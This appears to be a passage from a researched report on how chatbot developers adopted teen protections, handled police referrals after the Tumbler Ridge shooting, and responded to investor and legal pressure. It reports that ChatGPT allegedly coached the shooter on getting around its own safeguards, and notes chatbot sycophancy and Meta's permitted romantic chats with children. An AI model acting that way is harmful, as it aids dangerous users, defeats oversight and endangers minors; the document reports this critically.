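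OpenAI has the most entries, but not everything it announced was new. Character.AI and Meta had parental controls before OpenAI did, and YouTube was already checking users' ages. OpenAI began alerting parents about self-harm in chatbot conversations almost ten months before Meta did, so these alerts are the best place to look for one developer following another.

### The leaked Meta guidelines

Meta's first change in August 2025 had no visible connection to a rival. On 14 August, Reuters published an investigation by Jeff Horwitz into an internal Meta document on what its chatbots could say. The 200-page document was titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. It permitted chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to generate false medical information, but not to describe sexual actions to a child during role-play.

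Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It told Reuters that it had removed the passages on flirting and romance with children after the news agency sent questions earlier that month, before the article was published. Few safety changes have such a clear cause, since the company itself linked the removal to the questions.

Meta had not removed the passages after earlier warnings. US Senator Edward Markey wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about AI chatbots in September 2023, two years before his letter of 8 September 2025 about the affair (Markey, 2025). In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots had held explicitly sexual conversations with users who said they were minors. A company can blame reports like that on faulty software, but the leaked document was probably harder to explain away because it showed that Meta had put the permission in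 writing.

Meta had broken the general public's norm against sexual or romantic talk with children. Bicchieri defines every norm relative to a particular group, and here the disapproval that counted came from readers, parents and politicians. Other developers could not have disapproved of rules they had never seen. Bicchieri also observes that people may support a norm in public and break it in private when nobody can check. The same pattern appeared inside Meta, which said the document did not comply with its own broader policies.

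Such secrecy makes an industry norm hard to sustain, since developers need to believe that others are following it. Some developers now publish part of what Meta kept internal. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, the written rules for how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes the standing instructions that Claude receives before each conversation on its website. Rivals can read these, but publishing a rule does not prove that the chatbot follows it.

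### OpenAI and Meta, August and September 2025

In late August Meta went further, saying it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or inappropriate romance with teenagers, and to direct them to expert help instead. It also stopped teenagers from using characters such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl", as The Decoder (2025) reported. A spokesperson admitted that Meta had previously considered some of these conversations appropriate, and called the new rules interim changes. On 2 September, OpenAI promised parental controls.

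Each company had its own crisis, although the dates make it look as if OpenAI was answering Meta. Meta was dealing with the leak, and the Raines had sued OpenAI on 26 August, one week before OpenAI made its promise. OpenAI also said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it had begun building tools for families earlier that year. CNN's Lisa Eadicicco noted that the company had mentioned parental controls before and that the date was the new part. The lawsuit may have prompted OpenAI to set a deadline for work it had already begun.

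The two companies' first announcements also differed. Meta blocked whole subjects for teenagers. OpenAI planned to send conversations showing acute distress to a model that reasons for longer, and to let parents turn off features such as memory. Its later limits came closer to Meta's. Teenagers' accounts linked to a parent's got less sexual and romantic role-play, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025). KnowTechie's *OpenAI, Anthropic aim to protect teens from AI chatbots* reported that OpenAI also barred all discussion of suicide with teenagers, in response to a lawsuit over a teenager's death. Because the lawsuit explains that ban, the overlap with Meta is weak evidence of copying.

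The cost of these measures does little to show which explanation is right, because none was very expensive. Melodi Dincer of the Tech Justice Law Project, which helped prepare the Raines' complaint, called OpenAI's plan "the bare minimum" and said it suggested that many simple measures had been available all along. If she is right, OpenAI could have acted alone and had not been waiting for its rivals to share a large expense, and a lawsuit made it act sooner.

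When its parental controls went live on 29 September, OpenAI credited Common Sense Media and the attorneys general of California and Delaware with helping to shape its approach. It did not mention another developer. An industry norm would rest on what other developers expect, but OpenAI acknowledged only the expectations of campaigners and law enforcers.

Meta later adjusted its rule on self-harm. In July 2026 it said that more than 75 clinicians had reviewed Meta AI's replies, and that it was using their advice to make the chatbot acknowledge a teenager's feelings and not end the conversation too abruptly. OpenAI had consulted more than 90 physicians by August 2025. Companies that ask similar experts the same question may reach similar answers even if they ignore each other.

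### Age checks at OpenAI and Anthropic, December 2025

On 18 December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic announced steps to identify underage users. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) said that the company was in the early stages of rolling out age prediction. Anthropic already flagged users who said in a conversation that they were under 18, and it was developing a classifier, a small model that sorts conversations, to detect subtler signs that a user was underage.

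Neither announcement can have prompted the other, since the work takes longer than a day. Anthropic could still have followed OpenAI, which had described its plan three months earlier in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), and OpenAI could have followed YouTube. But Anthropic and OpenAI also had reasons that did not depend on a rival.

To predict whether a user is a minor, OpenAI's software considers how long the account has existed, when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the age the user gave. An adult wrongly treated as a minor can regain full access by sending a selfie to a verification company, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). OpenAI said in the same post that the system would let it "treat adults like adults". Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) linked the rollout to the company's preparations for adult content.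 Age prediction protects teenagers, but at the time it was also a step towards selling adult content.

Anthropic already had a minimum age and needed to enforce it. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* says the company disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor, and that users can get them back by proving their age through Yoti, an outside verification service. Law also contributes, since some US states now require app stores to verify users' ages and pass the information to developers. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* says Claude's mobile app uses that information to keep minors out. KnowTechie wrote that both December announcements came as lawmakers were increasing the pressure.

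Anthropic and OpenAI have connections through which a norm could spread. Both get their lists of crisis helplines from ThroughLine, and both have joined the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a non-profit that brings together companies, governments and charities. Anthropic said it had joined to "help strengthen industry progress", and FOSI's *The Family Online Safety Institute Welcomes OpenAI as Newest Member* quotes OpenAI's head of youth wellbeing on learning from experts there. A member finds out what its rivals do and what they expect of it, but membership alone doesn't show that those expectations changed a product.

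The December examples therefore show OpenAI and Anthropic adopting the same kind of tool for opposite purposes. OpenAI uses it to decide which version of ChatGPT a teenager gets, while Anthropic uses it to close the teenager's account. At most, they share the narrower rule that a developer should not simply believe the age a user types in.

### Meta's alerts to parents, July 2026

Meta began alerting parents about self-harm in chats with Meta AI in July 2026. Semafor's *AI companies move to protect teens* (2026) described this as following "OpenAI's lead". The designs are similar in that software flags a conversation, a person reviews it, and the company contacts a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's. Both companies also accept some false alarms. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was better to alert a parent than stay silent, and Meta said it would send an alert if a teenager's intent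 was ambiguous.

Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) instead says the alerts build on an Instagram feature that tells parents when a teenager repeatedly searches for terms about suicide or self-harm. When Meta announced that feature on 26 February, it also said a similar system for its chatbots would come later in the year, according to Weatherbed's *Instagram will alert parents if their kids 'repeatedly' search for self-harm topics* (2026).

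OpenAI widened its alerts on 13 July, three days before Meta's launch, to cover teenagers whom it bans for violent activity. The change appears in an update to OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of its post on parental controls. This change cannot have led Meta to start work on its product, which Meta had already announced in February. OpenAI's original alerts, from September 2025, came before that announcement and may have influenced Meta.

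Meta was also under heavy legal pressure. Ortutay (2026) reported that the company was in the middle of two trials when it announced the Instagram alerts, and one case in Los Angeles sought to hold social media companies responsible for harm to children. This gave Meta a strong reason to show that it kept parents informed, regardless of what OpenAI did.

The companies also share an adviser, which is better evidence for something like a norm. Larry Magid, who heads the online safety group ConnectSafely, said he had "advocated for this approach" and supported Meta's decision. ConnectSafely had also reviewed OpenAI's guide for families in December 2025, and OpenAI named it in January as one of the groups it was consulting on age prediction. Someone in Magid's position can point to one company's practice when asking another to match it. If he did so with Meta, the company would have had both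 beliefs that Bicchieri requires, that others were sending alerts and that people thought Meta should too.

There is no evidence that Magid persuaded Meta this way, and an outside advocate is not a fellow developer. The last condition is harder to meet, because Meta seems unlikely to lose interest in the alerts while the trials are under way, even if its rivals dropped theirs. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reported that a New Mexico court ordered Meta in August 2026 to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including some that involve AI chatbots, which makes this condition even harder to test.

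This pair has the clearest sequence and the most similar designs of the three. Meta probably learned something from OpenAI's example. But the Instagram feature and the trials explain why Meta acted, and the main evidence for a norm is that the two companies shared an adviser.

### Disagreement over the minimum age

Developers still disagree about whether teenagers should use general chatbots. Anthropic requires Claude users to be at least 18, saying that younger people are at greater risk of harm from chatbot conversations. OpenAI allows teenagers to use its chatbot from age 13 and designs a product for them. In July 2026 it argued that young people who do not practise with AI will be less prepared for adult life. Meta also allows teenagers, with a default content setting for ages 13 and over, but Character.AI has barred minors from open-ended chats.

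The companies draw opposite conclusions about the same risk, and their business incentives differ. Common Sense Media found that relatively few teenagers report using Claude directly, so Anthropic gives up little by excluding them. If OpenAI did the same, it would lose a large group of existing users, and perhaps their loyalty as adults.

Anthropic's age limit applies only to its own consumer products, so it does not determine who may use products that other companies build on Claude. In its child safety guidance, Anthropic tells those companies that they are best placed to deal with the risks because they control the design and choose the audience.

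This disagreement does not rule out every norm. Bicchieri's norms apply to particular situations, and people sometimes avoid a norm by avoiding the situation. Her example is the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers studied by the anthropologist Colin Turnbull. Anyone who accepted help had to return it, so some Ik repaired their roofs at night to keep others from offering. The obligation still existed, since avoiding it was their reason for working at night.

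The corresponding rule for chatbots would be that a developer who admits teenagers must give them extra protection. OpenAI and Meta follow this rule, and it doesn't apply to Anthropic, which admits only adults. All three try to keep minors out of romantic or sexual conversations with their chatbots, either by restricting the chatbot or by excluding minors. A norm this general could exist even though the companies disagree about the age limit.

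xAI poses a harder problem. It sold companion characters through Grok while other developers were limiting intimate conversation for teenagers. Selling companions to adults breaks no rule about minors, so it counts against a norm only if developers are supposed to treat emotional dependence as a risk at every age, and they plainly disagree about that. Bicchieri expects nearly all members of a small group to go along with its norms, so one exception among only six large developers is substantial.

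OpenAI has tried to create the missing agreement. Before the G7 summit in France in June 2026, it published nine principles on young people and AI in *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership*. It called on companies to estimate users' ages, assess risks to young people every year, offer parental controls and submit to independent audits. It also proposed an international institute for youth safety. A normative expectation might begin this way, with a developer openly telling its rivals what they ought to do.

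The principles also suit OpenAI. It already had age prediction and parental controls, so rivals without them would have to spend more to comply. One principle is that young people should have access to AI tools, which conflicts with Anthropic's rule for its own app. The proposal therefore includes OpenAI's side of the main disagreement. It would become an industry norm only if other developers accepted it as their own standard, and OpenAI's call for enforceable legislation suggests that it does not expect persuasion to be enough.

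### Safety as a selling point

Developers might adopt better safeguards without a norm if customers paid for them. Individual users often prefer a more agreeable chatbot, as the return of GPT-4o showed. But the person who chooses a chatbot is not always the person who uses it. A parent may prefer a product with time limits even if their teenager does not. A school has to answer to parents, and a business that offers a chatbot to its customers may want to avoid responsibility for a harmful reply.

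ChatGPT for Teens fits this reasoning. OpenAI presents it as a tool for learning as well as a safer product, with reminders that guide pupils through homework instead of giving them the answer. In *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide*, Ortutay (2026) wrote that these features could give the company more ways into schools. OpenAI already offers a version for teachers and works with governments on education, including a national rollout of ChatGPT in Estonia's schools.

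These are reasons for a company to expect a reward, but they don't show that it received one. Estonia's decision to use ChatGPT doesn't show how much the chatbot's safeguards mattered compared with its price, quality or fame. Better evidence would be a school system that rejected a cheaper chatbot because of a poor safety rating, or a developer that attracted more families after adding parental controls. OpenAI gave no such evidence when it launched ChatGPT for Teens.

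The way parental controls work also limits their commercial value. A teenager and a parent must both agree to link their accounts, and Semafor pointed out that teenagers have little incentive to do so or to give their real age. Parents may like the feature but never use it. A developer could therefore get most of the publicity from offering the controls even if few families turned them on.

Anthropic comes closest to competing directly on safety. In December 2025 it said its newest models had scored better on sycophancy than all other leading models when tested with Petri, a tool it had released publicly. Public tests like this address one premise of the race argument, that buyers cannot see how safe a product is, though they work better if someone other than the seller runs them.

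Anthropic advertises its models' low sycophancy, but it has described a conflict between reducing sycophancy and pleasing users. It had newer models continue old conversations, some of which had gone wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 37% of cases, and the larger Opus 4.5 in only 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, but reduced this tendency in Opus, partly because testing showed that the pushback could feel excessive to users. It thought this change probably explained Opus's lower score.

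## Users who threaten violence: when to tell the police

A developer can copy a rival's parental controls from an announcement more easily than it can copy the rival's judgement about when to call the police, because companies make those decisions in private. A warning to police may save lives, but a mistaken one can send armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel. Outsiders rarely hear about either outcome, because an attack that police prevent may never become public and a person wrongly reported has good reason to keep quiet.

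### From a flagged message to a police report

OpenAI's software flags conversations for human review, and a few serious cases go on to investigators who can notify the police. According to OpenAI's April 2026 description of the process, the software includes classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and tools that recognise copies of known files. Reviewers also look at the user's earlier behaviour. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. Investigators rate the risk against set criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The threshold for telling the police is an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

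A reviewer can be certain that a user's messages justify a ban and still doubt whether to tell the police, because that decision depends on what the user is likely to do next.

In ordinary English, "imminent" means the violence is expected soon, and "credible" means the user seems serious and able to carry it out. OpenAI's description gives no number of days or level of probability for either word. In earlier wording quoted by Futurism, OpenAI said only that it "may refer" a case involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm. In the April version, OpenAI says that it does notify the police, and that a user need not have specified a target, a means and a time.

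### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. She then killed six people at the local secondary school before killing herself. On 21 February, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 without telling the police.

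Over several days that June, she had described scenes of gun violence to the chatbot. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI, alleging that Altman was among the leaders who overruled a recommendation from the safety team.

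OpenAI says the account did not meet its threshold for telling the police. In a letter to Canadian ministers, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI also told the Globe and Mail that referring users too often could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson, a law firm campaigning on the case. Van Rootselaar was 17 at the time of the ban.

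After the ban, she returned to ChatGPT with a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but OpenAI found this account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* reported that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed OpenAI had contacted them after the shooting.

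A journalist, Mark Follman, revealed what some of the conversations contained. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its own safeguards. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes one of its replies: "Just be clever about it." If this is accurate, OpenAI had a problem with ChatGPT's replies as well as with its own decisions about whom to alert.

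The attack came eight months after the ban. US prosecutors allege that the shooter began discussing her preparations in November 2025 with a man in Washington state on Discord, a messaging service. OpenAI may have applied its threshold correctly in June if "imminent" is read literally, in which case the threshold itself was at fault. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it now. The company still uses the word "imminent", so it must now be reading the word more loosely or relying on other criteria.

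A referral might not have prevented the attack. Diab points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that the police already knew the shooter well. Officers had answered several mental health calls about her, the last in spring 2025. Within the previous two years, they had also seized guns from the home and later returned them to their lawful owner. A relative said the guns were returned about a month before the shooting. Police said in February that they had never seized the main weapon used at the school, though a court filing in November claims that they had returned a gun used in the attack. A report from OpenAI would have given the police a reason to examine that return more closely, but nobody can say whether they would have acted on it.

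### What ministers asked for and what OpenAI changed

Five Canadian politicians, four of them ministers, met OpenAI in Ottawa on 24 February. Ministers later called the meeting "disappointing", according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*, a news report. O'Leary replied two days later with four commitments:

- to keep revising the criteria for referrals with the Canadian government and experts, including how open OpenAI is about its reports to the police
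- to set up direct points of contact with the Canadian police, which she said the ministers had requested
- to direct users in distress to services in their own country or region
- to get better at detecting banned users who return, and to review periodically how readily its software flags possible violence

The letter also shows that the government did not prompt every change. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts and loosened its referral criteria "several months ago", before the shooting. Nobody outside the company could have noticed these changes at the time, and the claim helps OpenAI because it suggests the company had already found the flaw. Pressure from staff is one possible cause. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a digest of another Wall Street Journal report, describes a meeting where employees wanted to alert the authorities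 more often and the legal team argued for users' privacy.

Two later measures address cases like this more directly. In July 2026 OpenAI began alerting parents when it bans a teenager for violent activity, but only if the family has linked their accounts. For those families, it now has an option between banning the teenager without alerting anyone else and calling the police. On 30 October it announced that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, and would give teenagers less practical information about weapons even if they show no sign of violent intent. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat with someone who seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

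The same announcement contained OpenAI's first figure for recent referrals, more than 200 between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier number for comparison and did not say which countries received the reports or how many led to charges. The Wall Street Journal put the usual number at 15 to 30 a year, which gives a rough baseline. At the new rate, OpenAI would make at least 800 a year, or roughly 27 to 53 times as many. ChatGPT's audience grew by about half between October 2025 and December 2026, so growth alone cannot explain the rise. The two figures may not count exactly the same things, but a gap this wide suggests that OpenAI changed its practice as well as its wording.

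### What other developers say

Anthropic published a new privacy policy in June 2026, four months after the shooting. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8*, the policy lets the company give users' conversations to the police on its own initiative, without a court order, if it has a "good faith belief" that this is justified. The policy covers Claude's free and paid consumer plans, but not business accounts or other companies' products built on Claude.

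A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's new privacy policy*, calls the clause a legal response to the lawsuits accusing OpenAI of failing to act on dangerous users. This is an inference about motive, and the previous policy weakens it. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, that policy already let Anthropic disclose personal data when necessary to protect the health and safety of "you or any other person". The June change therefore spelled out a power Anthropic already had. The lawsuits may have prompted the change, but the new clause doesn't show that Anthropic now refers more people.

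Meta's general privacy terms, which ConductAtlas also quotes, allow the company to share information with law enforcement when it believes this is reasonably necessary to prevent illegal activity, among other purposes. Google and Microsoft have long had similar clauses in their general privacy policies. Users cannot learn from such clauses when a company will actually share their information.

Developers' wording is most similar on a different question: how to answer a police request in an emergency. OpenAI (2025) says it will disclose data without a court order if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. Anthropic makes an exception for an emergency that may cause "imminent physical harm or death". Both resemble the US Stored Communications Act, which allows but does not require communications providers to make such disclosures. The similarity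 probably comes from the statute rather than from one company copying the other.

### The therapist's duty to protect

Therapists faced this problem decades earlier. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. The therapist alerted the campus police, who detained the student briefly and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later.

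In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone if they conclude, or should have concluded by the standards of their profession, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to that person. This can mean warning the person, telling the police or taking some other step. California later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

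The Tarasoff duty is in one way stricter than OpenAI's policy, because the 1976 ruling applied to serious danger even if violence was not imminent. The later limit is narrower and might not cover a user who describes shootings without naming anyone. The ruling also relies on an established profession, since a court can ask what a competent therapist would have done only because therapists share training, licences and standards. Chatbot developers have no such shared practice, so "reasonable care" would be harder to define for them.

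A therapist usually knows a patient's history and can ask another question or arrange hospital care, while a developer's reviewer doesn't know the user and has only the text, though there may be months of it. Referring a threat to the police also may not prevent violence. Before Tarasoff's death, the police knew about the threat and released the man who had made it.

### Privacy and false alarms

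One judge in *Tarasoff* objected that patients who feared disclosure would avoid treatment or hide violent thoughts, leaving therapists less able to prevent harm. Chatbot users could react the same way, or move to a service that does not monitor them. The privacy argument that OpenAI's legal team reportedly made could therefore be compatible with safety.

Most people who write about violence never commit any, so even careful reviewers will report many who are harmless. Suppose software flags 100,000 users, 100 of whom would attack someone. If reviewers catch 90% of the real cases and wrongly refer 5% of the others, the police receive 90 useful reports and 4,995 mistaken ones. If a stricter threshold catches half of the real cases and wrongly refers 0.1% of the others, the police receive 50 useful reports and about 100 mistaken ones, but 50 attackers go unreported. These numbers are invented,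 and OpenAI has not published its real error rates.

Diab opposes a legal duty to report mainly because developers lack the context to judge which threats are real. The best reply is that the police often have that context. In Tumbler Ridge, officers knew about the shooter's mental health and access to guns, while OpenAI knew what she had been writing. A referral would have given officers both sets of information, but referrals work only if companies send few enough for officers to investigate each one properly.

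A case in Brazil can be used to argue both for and against reporting users to the police. Rijo cites a report that OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer who had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. OpenAI cites the case as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots. The man's lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If the replies were missing, investigators could not tell whether the chatbot had encouraged him or treated the conversation as fiction.

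Futurism warned of swatting, in which someone impersonates a victim and makes violent threats so that armed police raid the victim's home. The LessWrong post focuses more on the danger from governments. A company judges its own "good faith", and categories such as "illegal activity" become dangerous under a state that criminalises protest or being gay. A narrower rule, limited to threats of death or serious injury, would answer much of that objection. Outside review of past referrals would also help because it could expose mistakes without making conversations public.

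### A shared permission, but no shared threshold

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all allow themselves to contact the police without a court order, but they have not publicly agreed on when to do so. OpenAI says it notifies the police when a case meets its test, while Anthropic and Meta say only that they may share data. An industry norm would also require each developer to know roughly what the others do, and rivals can learn very little from OpenAI's single figure of "over 200".

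Governments have had a more visible influence than rivals. O'Leary's letter says the police contacts came from the ministers' request and doesn't credit a competitor with any of the changes. It mentions other developers only in an offer to help bring the industry together to develop best practices for referrals. Anthropic may have been following OpenAI when it rewrote its policy in June, or it may have been responding to the shooting and lawsuits that both companies had watched.

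Even so, Canadian ministers obtained promises that no law required. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, argued after the shooting that Parliament had never established what AI companies must do when their systems detect danger. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* noted that no Canadian regulator had the power to examine companies' decisions in such cases.

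US law requires companies to report the child sexual abuse material they find, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports by the company in the first half of 2026. For violence, OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but it has not committed to including the number of referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans.

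## What investors want and how it reaches the product

Most chatbot developers have relied on investors to pay for computing that users' payments do not cover. Investors put a price on the company, and its managers then decide what the product has to do to justify that price. Investors rarely ask a developer to remove a particular safeguard. They can also push developers towards caution, because an investor who fears a lawsuit may refuse to invest.

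### Growth behind a valuation

Character.AI expected its revenue to reach a rate of $50 million a year by the end of 2025, up from about $30 million that summer, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. A valuation of $1 billion was about 33 times the summer figure. If a later buyer would pay only ten times revenue, the company would need $100 million a year in revenue to keep the same valuation.

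A chatbot company can grow towards such a figure by attracting more users, keeping them longer or charging them more. A time limit or a ban on minors works against the first two. Managers can see this for themselves, so investors don't need to mention safeguards.

OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, when current and former employees sold shares to investors. The "Code Orange" memo set a target for daily users the same month. Any link between the valuation and the target is an inference, since a company can want more users for many reasons.

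### The next funding round and two attorneys general

A company that needs more funding also has to satisfy anyone who can block that funding. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. The total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI was then controlled by a non-profit and capped investors' profits, but investors wanted ordinary shares.

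The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have challenged the restructuring in court. Investors' demand for the restructuring therefore gave them power over the company. On 5 September 2025, ten days after the Raines sued, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to chatbots. They told the company that its safeguards had not worked and that safety was part of their review. Later that month, OpenAI introduced parental controls, which it credited partly to both offices.

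On 28 October, Jennings issued a statement of no objection and Bonta signed an agreement with the company. Their main terms on safety were:

- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the new company and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.
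- The foundation's safety and security committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, though he may observe its meetings.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must have no seat on the company's board.

California's agreement also commits OpenAI to keep taking measures to reduce risks to teenagers.

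SoftBank had not asked for any of these terms, but its deadline gave OpenAI more reason to settle quickly. The attorneys general cannot use that leverage again because OpenAI now has its new structure. They would have to go to court to enforce the terms.

### What directors may put ahead of profit

OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, and so is Anthropic. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must ultimately serve its shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. These directors could turn away a profitable group of users because the product harms those users, and shareholders would find that decision hard to challenge.

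The law permits such a choice but does little to compel it. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and they generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares. The parent of a teenager who died can sue over a defective product, but not over the directors' failure to give children's interests enough weight.

OpenAI's terms go further by excluding shareholders' interests from safety decisions. Their effect depends largely on what counts as a safety decision. Releasing a model that could help build a weapon clearly does, but managers could treat a friendlier personality or a target for daily users as an ordinary product decision. The sycophantic update of April 2025 showed how much harm such decisions can do. The foundation's independence is also limited, because when the terms took effect, all its directors except the committee's chair also sat on the company's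 board.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from Anthropic, can elect a majority of the company's directors. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, so they don't lose money if its value falls. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Anthropic has not publicly credited the trust with any safeguard for chatbot users. The company's ban on minors is weak evidence of the trust's influence because few teenagers used Claude anyway.

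A company can also give up its status as a benefit corporation. Elon Musk's xAI began as one in Nevada in 2023 but had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC reported in August 2025. By the time of the report, xAI was selling companion characters.

### Advertising

Advertising ties revenue more directly to time spent, since a longer conversation has room for more advertisements. Character.AI began showing them in mid-2025. Its monthly advertising income rose from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to about $2.5 million in August 2026, according to a sworn declaration by its chief executive, Colin Adams, described in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026). Active users spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on the service, compared with about 80 minutes in earlier reports.

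Advertisers may also want limits, because few brands want to appear beside a conversation about suicide. When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said it would not show advertisements to users who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be under 18, or near sensitive subjects such as mental health. It also said it did not optimise ChatGPT for time spent. These limits on advertising remove the direct income from a teenager's long conversation, but they do not make the conversation safer, and a teenager whom the software mistakes for an adult can still see advertisements.

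### Liability and insurance

Lawsuits threaten the value of investors' shares, and the Raines are also suing some of OpenAI's investors. Investors sometimes urge caution, as some of OpenAI's did over erotica.

Insurance can weaken this pressure. In the example of two competing firms, an expected penalty of 3 made strictness the better choice. If an insurer pays two-thirds of each claim, the firm's own expected loss falls to 1. If its rival is strict, the firm then gets 7 by being loose and 6 by being strict. An insurer can restore the incentive by charging careless firms more, but only if it can tell which firms are careless.

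The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. A month earlier, the newspaper had reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though some of its sources put the amount lower. It also reported that OpenAI had discussed setting aside investors' money for claims, which would leave investors bearing losses that insurance didn't cover.

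An exclusion should make a rich developer more careful, because the developer then pays for its own mistakes. It has less effect on a nearly bankrupt one, which loses little more from a large court award than from a small one. Neither report links an exclusion to a particular safeguard, so this route remains the least proven.

### Shareholder votes

Shareholders of a listed company can put a resolution to a vote. At Meta, a group led by the advisory firm Proxy Impact has repeatedly asked the board to set targets for child safety and publish yearly figures on whether harm is falling. In 2024 the proposal won about 18.5% of the votes, according to Proxy Impact. It returned to the ballot in 2025 and failed again.

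Despite the low overall share, close to 60% of the votes outside management's control backed the proposal in 2024. They could not pass it because Zuckerberg holds special shares with ten votes each, which give him about 61% of the voting power. Such resolutions are also usually advisory, so a board can ignore one that passes.

The proposal made a modest request: it asked Meta for measurements and left the choice of safeguards to the company. Yearly figures would still have let investors see whether the protections Meta announced worked. Leaked documents and court cases did far more to change Meta's chatbots. Shareholders of private developers have no comparable public vote. Even after OpenAI's planned stock sale, a shareholder vote might have little effect if the company's founders or its foundation kept control.

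### Character.AI's rise and its ban on minors

Several of these pressures acted on Character.AI, which two former Google employees founded in 2021. In 2023 it raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation, in a round led by the venture capital firm a16z (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). In 2024 Google licensed its technology and rehired the founders (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, to sell some assets to Disney*). Character.AI then stopped developing its own models and built on free ones from developers such as DeepSeek and Meta.

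By August 2025 Character.AI was looking for a buyer or new funding. It had 20 million monthly users that February, but PYMNTS reported that its operating costs were millions of dollars a month. It also faced two lawsuits over harm to children and an investigation by the Texas attorney general. The company later banned minors from open-ended chat.

Character.AI announced the ban on 29 October 2025, Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. The company first limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day and planned to end their access to chat by 25 November, though they could still make videos and interactive stories. In a statement quoted by Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, the company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than those of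 its peers.

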